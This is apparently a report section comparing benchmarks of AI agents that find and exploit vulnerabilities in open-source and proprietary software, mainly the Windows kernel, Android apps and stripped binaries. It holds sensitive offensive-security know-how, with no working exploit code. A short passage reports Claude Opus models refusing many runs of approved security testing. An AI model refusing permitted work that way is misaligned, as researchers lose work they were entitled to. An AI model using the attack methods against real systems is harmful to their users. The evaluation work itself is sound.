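| 10,000 hours by staff with the source | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| The same, plus 1 million hours by customers | 1.01 million | 1.1 million | 110,000 |
| The same, plus the equivalent of 1 million hours by the vendor's AI agents with the source | 2.01 million | 11.1 million | 1.11 million |

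Customer testing reduces the benefit of secrecy from a factor of 10 to about 9%, as Anderson predicted. The vendor's AI agents raise it again to a factor of 5.5, because lacking the source hinders the attacker but not the agents. Microsoft's use of MDASH suggests that large vendors have begun testing with agents. Outsiders can also run agents on open-source code, which would reduce the benefit of secrecy again.

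Theft of the source code has the opposite effect. Without the source, the customers' million hours of testing removed only as many flaws as 100,000 hours with it would have. After that testing, an attacker with stolen code therefore finds a flaw about nine times faster than an attacker would in the open-source version.

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson (2005) noted that readers had mistaken his theorem for a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones. The 2002 paper had already listed several ways the real world differs from the model. For example, when a researcher publishes a new type of attack, people can easily search the Linux source for places where it might work, while checking Windows takes test cases and special tools. Open-source programs may therefore be easier targets, at least for a while. Vendors also differ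 in how quickly they fix reported flaws. Anderson's team once gave a company nine months before publishing a flaw, and the company spent the whole time arguing about which department was to blame.

Testing isn't random. Anderson observed that one person may test a program until it appears very reliable, and a second tester may then quickly find several flaws. A new AI model could do the same to both open and closed programs, which would then be less secure than their hours of past testing suggest.

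Transfer depends most on the assumption that λ is the same for testers and attackers. An agent that can reconstruct readable code from a binary may lose less without the source than the product's testers did. Suppose again that all of FrameVault's testers worked without the source and that this slowed them tenfold. If it slows the agent only threefold, the agent needs 3,000 hours to find a flaw in the closed program, compared with 10,000 in the open one. An open-source score would then underestimate the danger to the proprietary product. If the agent were slowed more than tenfold, it would need longer on the closed program than on the open one, and the score would overestimate the danger. An evaluator can estimate the agent's λ by testing it on the same programs with and without their source code.

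## A repeatable benchmark on proprietary Windows code

Comparing agents on a commercial product, with or without its source code, requires attacking the same version repeatedly under the same conditions. An outsider would struggle to do this with FrameVault, but Kim and colleagues, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, did it for part of Windows. In their benchmark, DeepBinary, the agent reports as many flaws as it can find instead of looking for a particular one, and an automated grader checks each report.

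### Grading without a list of answers

The targets are 12 components of the Windows 11 kernel. Six handle files and disk images, three handle requests from programs on the same computer, and three handle network traffic. The smallest has about 1,100 functions and the largest almost 35,000. All 12 come with Windows and work under its default settings without special hardware. Kim and colleagues chose a single build, the update of 9 December 2025, so every agent attacks the same code.

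One agent's search of one target is a campaign, which has six steps:

1. The agent gets two new virtual machines, which are simulated computers running Windows, with no internet connection. One runs the target, and the other runs a debugger that shows what the first one's kernel is doing. The agent also gets a decompiler, but no source code.
2. The instructions name the target and ask for every crash that comes from a separate flaw. They don't hint at where to look, whereas SLYP, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, gave its agents entry points and a type of flaw.
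3. The agent searches until it has produced 3 million tokens. It has the powers of an ordinary user, so it can run its own programs and attach disk images it has made. This imitates an attacker whose victim opens a downloaded image or plugs in a USB drive.
4. For each flaw, the agent saves a PoC and a written explanation of the cause.
5. The grader runs the PoC on four new pairs of virtual machines, for up to three minutes each. The report fails unless the kernel crashes at least once.
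6. A language model, GPT-6 Sol, acts as the judge. It compares the explanation with the crash records, decides whether the flaw repeats an earlier one from the same campaign, and rates its severity.

For 11 of the 12 targets, two of the four replays use Driver Verifier, a Microsoft tool that stops the computer as soon as a driver performs an illegal operation, such as writing past the memory allocated to it. It catches some of the errors a sanitizer would, but works without the source code.

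The judge treats two reports as one flaw if a single minimal repair would fix both. Suppose FrameVault used the same faulty code to copy captions from two types of picture file. A file of either type could crash it, but one length check would prevent both crashes, so the judge would count them as one flaw. A simpler grader might group crashes by comparing the lists of functions that were running at each one. Kim and colleagues tested that method on 48 reproductions of ten flaws, and it sorted them into 20 groups.

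Each severity rating has a dollar value taken from Microsoft's bounty programme: $8,000 for a flaw that could give a local user higher privileges, $5,000 for one that could let an attacker run code through network traffic or a disk image, $2,000 for an information leak and $500 for a crash. These are the programme's maximum general awards, not actual payments. The agents never have to exploit a flaw, so a rating of "could run code" is based on the type of mistake and how an attacker would reach it.

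DeepBinary also has a partial answer key, which the agents never see. The researchers derive it from Windows updates with a tool called WinDiffer. A language model picks out the changes that look like security fixes, an agent traces each one to the flaw it fixed, and the researchers check the results by hand. They identified 228 flaws in the December build that Microsoft fixed between January and September 2026. WinDiffer records when each fix became public, so the researchers can tell whether a model might have seen it in training.

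### What the agents found

Kim and colleagues ran 204 campaigns, which took 4,119 agent-hours and cost $53,500 in model fees. The main comparison used 84 of these campaigns, in which seven models each searched the 12 targets once. In the table, a flaw that two models found counts twice, once for each model.

| Model | Reports | Unique flaws | Still crash Windows nine months later | Estimated bounty | Model fees |
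|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 138 | 116 | 46 | $296,500 | $4,318 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65 | 56 | 23 | $160,000 | $9,788 |
| Grok 4.7 | 42 | 25 | 11 | $57,500 | $4,120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24 | 19 | 13 | $68,000 | $208 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 15 | 11 | $30,000 | $2,478 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 13 | 5 | $38,000 | $5,020 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 4 | 1 | $11,000 | $92 |
| **All** | **334** | **248** | **110** | **$661,000** | **$26,023** |

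The benchmark separates the models clearly, which CyberGym no longer does. The ranking depends slightly on the measure, since DeepSeek found fewer flaws than Grok but more serious ones. DeepSeek also cost a twentieth as much. The ranking differs from the one for ordinary programming. DeepSeek has the highest reported score of the seven models on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, but it found only about a sixth as many flaws here as GPT-6 Sol.

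Sol's lead over Opus comes entirely from three components that read disk images. Sol found 99 flaws in them and Opus found 39, while each found 17 in the other nine targets. The three components account for 75% of findings, so the two models might have tied on a different selection of Windows components. As with ExploitGym's kernel tasks, a single total doesn't show how much the result depends on one group of targets.

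Grok found 18, 6 and 1 flaws in successive thirds of its token budget, while Sol found 51, 22 and 43. A test that stopped after the first million tokens would have cost about a third as much and ranked the top four models in the same order, but it would not have shown that Sol kept finding flaws throughout the rest of its budget.

Reading the flawed code was rarely enough to find the flaw. The 248 findings trace back to 154 functions, and each model looked at between 47% and 89% of these. GLM looked at 113 but reported flaws in only 13. After about 600,000 tokens, GLM found a flaw in a function that all six other models had read within their first 58,000. The models also differed in how well they tested their ideas. GLM and Sol each ran about 13,000 experiments, but GLM caused 76 crashes and Sol caused 431.

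### Old flaws, new flaws and missed flaws

In September 2026, Kim and colleagues ran the PoCs again on that month's Windows build, which was nine months newer than the one the agents had searched. PoCs for 110 of the 248 findings in the main comparison still crashed it. After merging duplicates and adding the flaws from their tests of different tools, the researchers had 146 distinct defects for which Microsoft had apparently released no fix.

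Most of these are minor. The judge rated 82 of the 146 as denial of service, meaning an attacker could only crash the computer, and 43 as information leaks. Nine could give a local user higher privileges, and 12 could let an attacker run code. The serious flaws were much more likely to have disappeared. In the main comparison, 10 of the 64 findings in the two most serious classes still crashed the September build, compared with 50 of the 70 denial-of-service findings. For 48 of the other 54 serious findings, Microsoft had fixed the exact defect the agent reported. The agents were therefore finding many of the same serious flaws as Microsoft and the people who report to it.

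Microsoft's fixes for only 58 of the 228 known flaws in the partial answer key blocked any PoC from the main comparison, even counting fixes that blocked one indirectly. Sol's PoCs matched 37 of the 58. Seven models with about a day per target thus missed about three quarters of the flaws that Microsoft repaired over the next nine months, so a model can report over a hundred flaws without having searched thoroughly.

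There were also plenty of flaws left to find. Of the 70 distinct defects from the main comparison that survived to September, only 16 appeared in more than one model's reports. Of the full 146, 58 appeared only in a single run of the tool tests.

The answer key is also incomplete, because it leaves out flaws that Microsoft hadn't fixed by September and any fixes that WinDiffer missed. Every report needs a kernel crash, so an agent gets no credit for finding a flaw such as a missing permission check in Windows. DeepBinary isn't restricted to open-source code, but it still has much of fuzzing's bias toward memory errors.

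### Taking away the tools

Kim and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol to measure how much an agent's tools matter, changing one thing at a time. They gave the model 2 million tokens per campaign. Each run covers all 12 targets. Ghidra, IDA Pro and Binary Ninja are decompilers.

| Tools | Runs | Unique flaws per run | Difference from Ghidra | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra, with symbols | 3 | 70 | | |
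| IDA Pro, with symbols | 3 | 85 | +22% | −3% to +93% |
| Binary Ninja, with symbols | 3 | 87 | +24% | −2% to +100% |
| Ghidra, without symbols | 1 | 44 | −37% | −54% to −4% |
| No disassembler server | 1 | 23 | −67% | −83% to −57% |

The agent uses the disassembler server to read decompiled code, search it and follow links between functions. Losing this server hurt results the most, even though Sol could still see machine instructions in the debugger. Half of its 12 campaigns found nothing. In the other six, the first report typically came after 651,000 tokens, compared with 160,000 with Ghidra.

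The symbols result is less certain. Its interval, calculated by repeatedly resampling the 12 targets, runs from a trivial loss to a loss of more than half, and there was only one run without symbols. However, Sol's totals in three runs with the same decompiler differed by at most 21% of their average, so a 37% drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The whole loss came from the components that handle files and disk images. There, Sol ran more experiments without symbols, but the share that caused a crash fell from 4.0% to 1.5%. In the other components it found slightly more flaws without symbols, but the interval, from 44% fewer to 162% more, is too wide to support a useful conclusion. The grader accepted every report Sol made without symbols as a valid flaw, so its reports didn't become less reliable.

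### Whether the models remembered the fixes

Network isolation stops an agent from looking up a fix but can't remove what the model learned about it in training.

Kim and colleagues compared the date of each fix with each model's training cutoff, or with the model's release date if no cutoff was published. By this rule, models could have learned of at most 27 of the 248 findings (11%) from public updates. Five of Sol's 116 findings were among them. Removing all 27 leaves the top three models in the same order, and the only change in the ranking is that Kimi and DeepSeek swap places.

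They also tested whether the models did better on flaws whose fixes could have been in their training data. For the four models with published cutoffs, they compared the odds of finding a flaw that Microsoft fixed after the cutoff with the odds for one fixed before it. If the models often benefited from having trained on the fixes, the odds ratio would be well below 1. It was 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 1.83. This gives no sign that memory helped, but it can't rule out a fairly large effect, since the interval includes 0.5. Only 57 of the 228 fixes came out before July, which left few older flaws to compare.

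The dates track only Microsoft's updates. Models have probably also read a lot about how Windows works and about earlier flaws in the same components, so they may recognise a similar mistake in a new place. That would be closer to expertise than to recalling a memorised answer, but it would help less on a product that few people have written about.

Evaluators can at least limit this problem in DeepBinary by moving the whole test to a newer Windows build once models' training data covers the current one. They would then have to rerun the older models too.

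### The top model as judge

GPT-6 Sol found the most flaws and also judged all the reports, including its own. If it favoured its own style of explanation, that could have inflated its score. OpenAI, which makes Sol, supported the experiments with a grant.

Most of the grading left little room for favouritism. Of the 58 reports that failed in the main comparison, 57 failed for mechanical reasons: a missing file, a PoC that didn't build, or no verified crash. These rules can still be unfair, because ten of Kimi's 16 failures were PoCs that took too long to build, and some of those reports may have described real flaws.

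Kim and colleagues also tested the judge on cases with known answers:

- It accepted 30 public reports of real kernel flaws every time.
- It rejected every one of 30 reports in which the researchers had paired a real crash with a false explanation.
- It recognised all 48 reproductions of the ten flaws as duplicates.
- It matched the vendor's severity label in 95% of its answers.

Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in the same role, so laboratories that distrust an OpenAI judge have an alternative.

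The duplicate test could not show whether the judge wrongly merges distinct reports, because all 48 reports were duplicates and a judge that merged everything would also have scored 100%. In the tool tests, reviewers reversed seven of the judge's 70 merges. In total, they corrected 10 of the 334 verdicts in the main comparison and 54 of the 892 in the tool tests, mostly on severity or duplicates. The published results therefore depend partly on human corrections, and another laboratory would need its own reviewers to match them.

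Corrections at this rate couldn't close the gap between Sol's 116 findings and Opus's 56, but they could affect the comparison between Kimi's 15 and GLM's 13. Chance could affect it too, because each model searched each target only once and the researchers measured the variation between runs only for Sol. Opus ran in Claude Code, Grok in Grok Build, and the other five models in OpenAI's Codex, so part of any difference may come from the coding agent.

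### What another laboratory could rerun

The crashes repeat well. For 186 of the 248 findings, the PoC crashed Windows in all four replays, and requiring this for every finding would not change the models' ranking by estimated bounty. When an agent repeats its search, it finds a similar number of flaws, but many of them are different, and 58 defects were found in only one run.

To repeat the whole test, another laboratory would first need the same version of Windows. Kim and colleagues don't say whether they share their Windows image, the disk from which the virtual machines start, and Microsoft's standard licence would probably require them to get permission to share it. Similar obstacles partly motivated *Assemblage* (2024), a system that builds Windows programs for research. The paper gives licensing as one reason that good collections of harmless binaries are hard to obtain. But Kim and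 colleagues create their image with a script, so a laboratory with that script, its own licensed copies of Windows and the December 2025 update could build an equivalent one.

The researchers point readers to a GitHub repository for more information but don't specify whether it contains the 35,000 lines of code behind the benchmark, the answer key or the agents' reports. Some of this material may have to stay private for a while, because publishing PoCs for 146 unfixed defects would help attackers. Without those PoCs, however, outsiders can't confirm the findings.

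DeepSeek's 12 campaigns cost $208 in total, not counting the judge or the virtual machines, so fees needn't be an obstacle. DeepSeek's weights are public, so others can keep running the same model. OpenAI could change or withdraw Sol, and then nobody could exactly reproduce its score or its verdicts.

The best evidence that others can rerun DeepBinary would be a run by another group. Kim and colleagues write that several leading AI laboratories have adopted it for their newest models, and they cite OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as an example. But they report no score for GPT-6.2 and don't say who ran the test or on which targets. The example would be good evidence that the benchmark works outside Illinois if OpenAI ran it on its own machines, but much weaker evidence if the Illinois team ran it for OpenAI.

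OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers the cyber tests behind the company's risk rating. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes two others. In the first, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In the second, the security company Irregular had the model look for unknown flaws in widely used systems, and it found and exploited several. The first test uses largely open-source targets. The second may include proprietary software, but outsiders can't repeat it yet because the flaws are still going through disclosure.

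### How unusual Windows is

Microsoft does a lot that makes its software easier to test, including publishing symbols for its own drivers, which the benchmark downloads before each campaign. Without these symbols, Sol found about a third fewer flaws. This probably underestimates what an evaluator loses on other products, because the agent still had a kernel debugger from Microsoft, the grader still had Driver Verifier, and the researchers could still date fixes by comparing regular updates. FrameVault's maker offers none of these, and a firewall or a hosted service would be even harder to test.

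Third-party Windows drivers, which generally lack public symbols, are an intermediate case. CNews' *Скоростное исследование стоимостью $600 выявило больше 100 «дыр» в ядре Windows* (2026) reports that the researchers Yaron Dinkin and Eyal Kraft collected 1,873 driver binaries from Microsoft's update catalogue, manufacturers' websites and public repositories. They chose 202 high-risk drivers and had AI agents search them for flaws, using an emulator to load the drivers without the hardware. The agents reported 521 suspected flaws, and the researchers confirmed by hand that more than 100 were exploitable on current versions of Windows 11. The project took about a month and cost $600.

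That search for flaws didn't compare models under fixed conditions, as a benchmark would. But it shows that outsiders can obtain and run proprietary drivers from companies such as AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Dell, and those are the main requirements for extending DeepBinary beyond Microsoft's code. Moving to another operating system would take more work. Kim and colleagues say it would require a new system image, a new debugger connection and a new table of severity ratings.

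DeepBinary therefore shows that some proprietary software can be tested repeatably. However, Windows runs on any ordinary computer, and its owner supplies unusually good tools. Nobody has yet done the same for a firewall or a business system such as Oracle's.

### Android apps with and without their source

MobileCybench, the Android benchmark by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, combines some advantages of open-source and proprietary targets. Its 13 apps are open source, so others can rerun the benchmark. In half of the tests, though, the agent gets only the app's installation file, with the code obfuscated. An attacker can usually get such a file for a commercial app too.

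The graders are 495 small programs called probes, each checking one rule the app should enforce. Home Assistant, for instance, can unlock a front door when its owner's phone arrives home, so one probe checks whether another app has falsified the phone's location. Nothing crashes when that happens. In the tests where the attacker controlled another app on the same phone, 80 attempts succeeded. All 80 broke a rule specific to the app, and the general probes for crashes, leaked secrets and altered records detected none of them. A grader like DeepBinary's, which requires a crash, would probably have missed them too.

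Zhang, Huang and colleagues ran five agents on each app, with two attempts at each task. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol in the open-source coding agent OpenCode, broke at least one rule in seven of the 13 apps when it attacked from the same phone without source code. When the attacker had only an ordinary account on the app's server, all five agents succeeded on the same two of 12 apps.

Adding the source code raised the agents' success rate only modestly. Across all agents and both kinds of attack, they broke a rule in 36 of 125 cases without the source and 41 of 125 with it. The number of distinct flaws they found rose proportionally more, from 12 to 17. Seven flaws turned up only with the source and two only without it.

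Refusals make it harder to measure how much access to source code helps. Claude Opus 5 refused to continue in 42% of its runs and Opus 4.8 in 25%, even though Anthropic had approved the researchers for security work. Neither model's success rate changed when it was given the source code, while the three agents that didn't refuse all improved. The apps' code is public, so the models may have already learned some of it, and the source might make a bigger difference for an app whose code has never been published.

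## What an agent loses when it cannot read the source

Having the source code made only a modest difference in the Android tests, but an obfuscated Android app still retains its data types and much of its code's structure. Compiled C and C++ programs, such as the Windows kernel and the libraries in CyberGym, retain far less. Without the source, an agent attacking one of them has to work out what the code does before it can look for mistakes.

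### What compilation removes

This is the part of PhotoShelf, the fictional open-source picture program, that copies a caption, after its developers have added the missing length check:

```c
/* A thumbnail has room for 64 characters of caption. */
void copy_caption(Thumbnail *thumb, const Picture *picture)
{
    if (picture->caption_length <= MAX_CAPTION)
        memcpy(thumb->caption, picture->caption, picture->caption_length);
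}
```

From a stripped binary, a decompiler might produce this:

```c
void FUN_00101a30(long param_1, long param_2)
{
    if (*(uint *)(param_2 + 0x18) < 0x41)
        memcpy((void *)(param_1 + 0x20), *(void **)(param_2 + 0x10),
               *(uint *)(param_2 + 0x18));
}
```

The program's logic is unchanged. Since 0x41 is hexadecimal for 65, the program still copies at most 64 characters. The standard copying function, memcpy, keeps its name because the program uses that name to find it in a system library at run time. But the comment is gone, the function's name has been replaced by its address, and the caption appears only as the data 0x20 (32) bytes into an unlabelled block of memory.

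In the version before the fix, the "if" line would be missing. A reader of the source could still learn from the comment, or from the definition of a thumbnail, that the caption has room for only 64 characters. The decompiled function does not give the size of that space, so the agent has to infer it from other code that uses the same memory. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on stripped binaries, describes this problem with decompiled code, which is readable but often hides which object the program is using and where that object ends.

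Symbols restore some of the names. With Microsoft's public symbols, a decompiler can label a Windows function SetPrintTicket, but the buffer it fills still appears as a numbered position in an object. Kim and colleagues compared the output of three decompilers on the same 3,873 Windows functions. Where the code used a field at a fixed position, IDA Pro supplied the field's name 14% of the time, Binary Ninja 9% and Ghidra 2%. In their Windows benchmark, GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws without symbols and 67% fewer without the disassembler server.

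Without the source, an agent loses data types as well as names. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* reports that agents do poorly on Windows drivers when they see only machine code, and that they raise more false alarms when the decompiler fails to recognise a structured record. The researchers therefore added definitions of Windows data types to their decompiler and had a language model rename variables and functions before the search began. They don't give figures for the improvement. In another case, the decompiler was accidentally not running when an agent began work on a closed-source Apple driver, but the agent still found problems using a basic disassembler, which suggests that a decompiler isn't always essential.

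Agents can sometimes recover part of the source. When the same researchers examined the firmware of small devices, they asked the agent which open-source projects the firmware probably contained. The agent looked for flaws in the public code of those projects, then checked whether the device contained the same code. This wouldn't work on code the manufacturer wrote itself.

An agent can miss a flaw even when it has the source. Zheng and colleagues describe a program that reads a number from a file, sets aside eight bytes for each item, and then stores that many items. If the number is large enough, the multiplication by eight overflows and the program sets aside too little memory. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6 with the full source, located the right lines but overlooked the multiplication and dismissed the flaw. The researchers' own system, which traces data through the program and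 tests each suspected flaw by running the program, found the flaw in a stripped binary. They chose this example to make their case, so it isn't evidence of how often agents misread source code.

### From finding a flaw to triggering it

*Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* scored finding vulnerabilities and triggering them separately on 20 Windows COM objects. The objects have 379 entry functions, which other programs can call, and 64 of these functions were vulnerable. The flaws were race conditions, in which two calls arrive at nearly the same time and one releases memory that the other is still using.

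The researchers tested Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, and their own agent, SLYP, with each of the two models. No agent had the source code. By default, Codex and Claude Code could decompile and disassemble functions and look them up by name, with the help of Microsoft's public symbols. In some tests the researchers added SLYP's more specialised tools, which do three things:

- They work out where indirect calls lead. In many C++ programs, the decompiled code shows only a position in a table of functions, and the agent has to discover which function is there.
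- They look up how to start each Windows component and what data its functions expect, and they generate a template for a test program.
- They compile the agent's PoC, run it on a Windows machine under a debugger, and report any crash.

For triggering, the researchers gave the agents the vulnerable functions and grouped the flaws into 40 cases.

| Agent | Tools | Vulnerable functions found (of 64) | False alarms | Cases triggered (of 40) |
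|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Default | 61 | 5 | 0 |
| Codex | Default, plus compiling and running PoCs | – | – | 13 |
| Codex | All | 64 | 7 | 22 |
| Claude Code | Default | 49 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Default, plus compiling and running PoCs | – | – | 13 |
| Claude Code | All | 62 | 4 | 26 |
| SLYP with GPT-5.4 | All | 64 | 2 | 23 |
| SLYP with Opus 4.6 | All | 64 | 4 | 27 |

The default agents found most of the flaws but triggered none. They had no way to compile a proof of concept or test it against Windows, and having the complete source would not have changed that, so missing source code can't be the main reason they triggered none. Once they could run their attempts and see what happened, each triggered 13 cases.

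The remaining tools roughly doubled that number, and some of this gain probably makes up for the missing source. An outsider has to extract the definitions of a component's functions from the Windows registry and supporting files, while someone at Microsoft could read them in the source code. Even the best agent still failed to trigger 13 of the 40 cases. Race conditions are hard to trigger with or without source because the two calls have to coincide, and how much source would have helped is unknown because the study had no runs with it.

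Weaker models lost more at the triggering stage. In SLYP, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 42 of the 64 functions but triggered only five of the 40 cases. GPT-5.4-mini found 59 functions, nearly as many as the full GPT-5.4, but triggered 15 cases, while the full model triggered 23. A benchmark that scored only whether models found the faulty function would have made these models look much closer together than they were.

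The discovery scores are probably too high. The researchers told the agents which kind of flaw to look for and counted each agent's best of three runs on each object. The list of 64 functions includes those that the three agents reported and the researchers confirmed with working PoCs, plus flaws that other people had already reported, so it would omit any flaw that everyone missed. The agents still did far better than the researchers' version of a conventional tool for detecting this kind of flaw, which found at most 35 of the functions while raising 216 false alarms.

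The project uncovered 39 zero-days in Windows. Microsoft assigned 23 CVEs and paid $203,000 in bounties, which confirms independently that the work found real flaws. Agents can evidently find flaws in proprietary binaries, but neither the benchmark nor the bounties measure how many more they would have found with the source code.

### From triggering a flaw to exploiting it

In CyberBinGym, Wijayadi and colleagues tested agents on open-source programs without giving them the source. They started with the tasks from CyberGym, whose programs contain sanitizers. Even without source files or symbols, a sanitizer's built-in checks and error messages can reveal where the flaw is. The researchers therefore recompiled the programs without sanitizers for the agents and kept copies with sanitizers for grading.

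Many programs were dropped because they no longer compiled after this process or because the flaw no longer triggered reliably. That left 604 working pairs, each with one vulnerable and one patched version. The researchers chose 100 pairs from 53 projects and rated 20 as low complexity, 40 as medium and 40 as high. They also included more of the rarer kinds of memory error than a random sample of the 604 would have contained.

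The agent receives stripped binaries of the program from before and after the fix, but no source and no description of the flaw. It is in the same position as an attacker who downloads a security update to attack people who haven't installed it. Comparing the two versions can reveal what the developers fixed, but the fix may be hard to spot among the many unrelated changes they made at the same time. The median program has 2,794 functions, and the median pair differs by 1,003 lines of source code across about 30 files.

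Each task has two scores. The agent gets credit for what the researchers call recovering the flaw only if it submits a file that passes the same differential check as in CyberGym, so this score measures whether the agent can trigger the flaw. It gets credit for exploitation only if it attacks a running copy of the vulnerable program and reads a secret file that the program's own account can't open. The researchers checked each success by hand for shortcuts. Since there are 100 tasks, the numbers in the table are also percentages.

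| Agent and model | Triggered | Exploited | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 | $28.11 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 | $14.90 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 | $38.34 | 5.8 hours |

Codex and Claude Code were almost equal at triggering flaws, but Codex exploited more than three times as many targets. Some of the unexploited programs may have been impossible to exploit, so Wijayadi and colleagues also looked at the 22 tasks that at least one agent had exploited. Of these, Codex got no further than a crash in two, Claude Code in 13 and Kimi Code in 17. In one task, all three crashed the data-processing software Apache Arrow. Claude Code concluded that the flaw allowed it only to read memory, whereas Codex kept experimenting with the input until it gained control of the program.

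An exploit didn't have to use the flaw the developers had patched. In four of the 26 successful runs, Codex rejected the patched flaw as too weak and looked for another in the old version. The exploitation score, unlike ExploitGym's, therefore measures whether the agent could break into the program by any route.

None of the runs had source code, so the experiment can't show how much harder exploitation is without it. Agents that can read the source also struggle to get from triggering a flaw to exploiting it, so the steep drop at that step isn't evidence that missing source makes exploitation harder. In ExploitGym, where agents received the source and an input that already triggered the flaw, the best agent exploited 17% of the targets. The two benchmarks use different models and flaws, but turning a crash into control of the program is clearly difficult with or without source.

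The researchers did vary other conditions for Codex:

| Change | Tasks | Triggered | Exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the patched binary | 20 | 11 → 18 | 2 → 5 |
| Adding a description of the flaw | 50 | 45 → 43 | 12 → 10 |
| Raising reasoning from none to maximum | 20 | 6 → 18 | 0 → 5 |
| Turning on standard defences | 20 that Codex had exploited | 18 → 15 | 20 → 2 |

With the patched binary, the share of flaws that Codex triggered rose from 55% to 90%. The patched version shows which parts of the program changed, and the agent can run it to check whether a crash has disappeared. Source code might help similarly, because it also narrows the search. The descriptions made little difference when the agent already had both binaries. With them, Kimi Code triggered 35 of 50 flaws, up from 32.

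Chance could account for part of these changes. In a separate test, Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex three times on each of 20 tasks. On average, a single run triggered the flaw in 68% of the tasks, while at least one of the three runs triggered it in 90%. Codex was even less consistent at exploiting the flaws, succeeding at least once on five tasks but not in all three runs of any task.

That inconsistency also makes the last row of the table hard to interpret. The researchers selected those 20 tasks because Codex had exploited them, so Codex would have failed many of them on a second run even without the defences. The defences probably stopped some attacks, as the records of individual runs suggest, but they can't explain the whole fall from 20 to two.

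CyberBinGym's headline figure can't be compared directly with CyberGym's. Codex triggered 88% of the flaws in CyberBinGym without source, and Tian and colleagues cite 84.5% on CyberGym for an agent that had it. However, CyberGym's standard task gives the agent a description and the old source code but not the patched program, while CyberBinGym provides the patched program but neither of the other two. The agents and models also differ, and the 100 CyberBinGym tasks were deliberately chosen to be a mixture of the flaws that could still be rebuilt. Codex's 55% without the patched binary is closer to the position of someone who has only an old copy of a program, but it comes from just 20 tasks. A fair test would give Codex the source of the same 100 programs and change nothing else.

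### Linux with source, Windows without

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces KEX-bench, which appears to offer a more direct comparison because the same agents attack Linux with its source code and Windows without it. The benchmark's 45 tasks use 40 published flaws in the two kernels. The agent has to gain a specific kind of control over the kernel, such as reading or changing memory that should be out of reach. Security researchers call this an exploit primitive because an attacker could use it as one part of a complete attack. A crash earns no credit, but the agent doesn't have to take over the whole computer.

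In every task, the agent gets a description of the flaw and the security patch. Jang and colleagues also ran each task with a reference PoC, so that the agent didn't have to work out how to trigger the flaw. They tested 11 combinations of agent and model. The strongest was Claude Code with Opus 4.6:

| Result for the strongest agent | Linux (25 tasks) | Windows (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered a kernel fault, without a reference PoC | 21 (84%) | 5 (25%) |
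| Completed the task, without a reference PoC | 14 (56%) | 1 (5%) |
| Completed the task, with a reference PoC | 23 (92%) | 8 (40%) |

On Windows, the agent usually failed without causing a confirmed crash. This happened in 15 of the 20 tasks, compared with four of the 25 on Linux. When it did crash the kernel, it got no further in four of five Windows tasks, compared with seven of 21 on Linux. The reference PoCs raised the Windows score from one to eight, but the agent still completed a much smaller share of tasks there than on Linux. So the agent did worse on Windows at both triggering and exploiting flaws. KEX-bench doesn't test whether an agent can find a flaw, because the description and patch already point to it.

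It would be easy to attribute this difference to the missing source code. Jang and colleagues warn against doing so, because the Linux and Windows tasks also differ in several other ways:

| | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Source that the agent can read and search | Decompiled drivers, before and after the patch |
| Goal | Reveal a hidden kernel address (9 tasks), redirect the kernel's execution (6), read monitored memory (6) or overwrite it (4) | Write a chosen value to a chosen address (20 tasks) |
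| Testing tools | Sanitizer and a Linux debugger | Windows debugger running on a second virtual machine |
| Limit on tool calls | 200 | 300 |

The difference in goals alone could produce a large gap between the Linux and Windows scores. Every Windows task requires the agent to write one exact value to one exact place, and no Linux task has the same requirement. The nearest Linux equivalent is overwriting monitored memory, where the agent may change any one of several monitored blocks. If the Windows goal is harder, the Windows score would be lower even if Microsoft published all its source code.

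Some of the difference in tools comes from source access. For example, outsiders can add a sanitizer to Linux but not to Windows. An evaluator studying what attackers face would count the lack of a sanitizer as part of the disadvantage of closed source. To measure how much reading the source helps, an evaluator would instead give the agent the same testing tools with and without the source.

The Windows agents were allowed more calls, but working through decompiled code may also take more, so the call limits may still favour Linux. Among attempts with a reference PoC, 29 of the 187 Windows failures used at least 90% of their allowed calls, as did 17 of the 195 Linux failures. Jang and colleagues reran five of the Windows failures with a limit of 600 calls, and one succeeded. They had also rewritten the instructions, so that success may not be due to the extra calls.

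The size of the gap also depends heavily on the software around the model. With reference PoCs, Jang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both Claude Code and OpenCode:

| Agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Linux | Windows | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 19 of 25 (76%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 51 points |
| OpenCode | 10 of 25 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 10 points |

The gap shrank by four fifths between the two rows, even though the model, the tasks and the access to source were the same. It more likely shrank because Claude Code made better use of the feedback available on Linux than because the value of source code depends so heavily on the agent using it. Chance also affects the results. When Jang and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on the 25 Linux tasks five more times, it completed between eight and 13 of them per run.

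KEX-bench is still useful for comparing agents on the same tasks, and its Windows results show that the agents of early 2026 found those tasks very hard. It can't show how many of the failed tasks the agents would have solved with access to the source code.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To isolate the effect of source code, an evaluator would need to test the agent on a set of open-source programs, such as PhotoShelf, and a set of proprietary ones, such as FrameVault. The agent would attack each program with and without its source. The percentages below are invented to show how the comparison works.

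| | With source | Without source |
|---|---|---|
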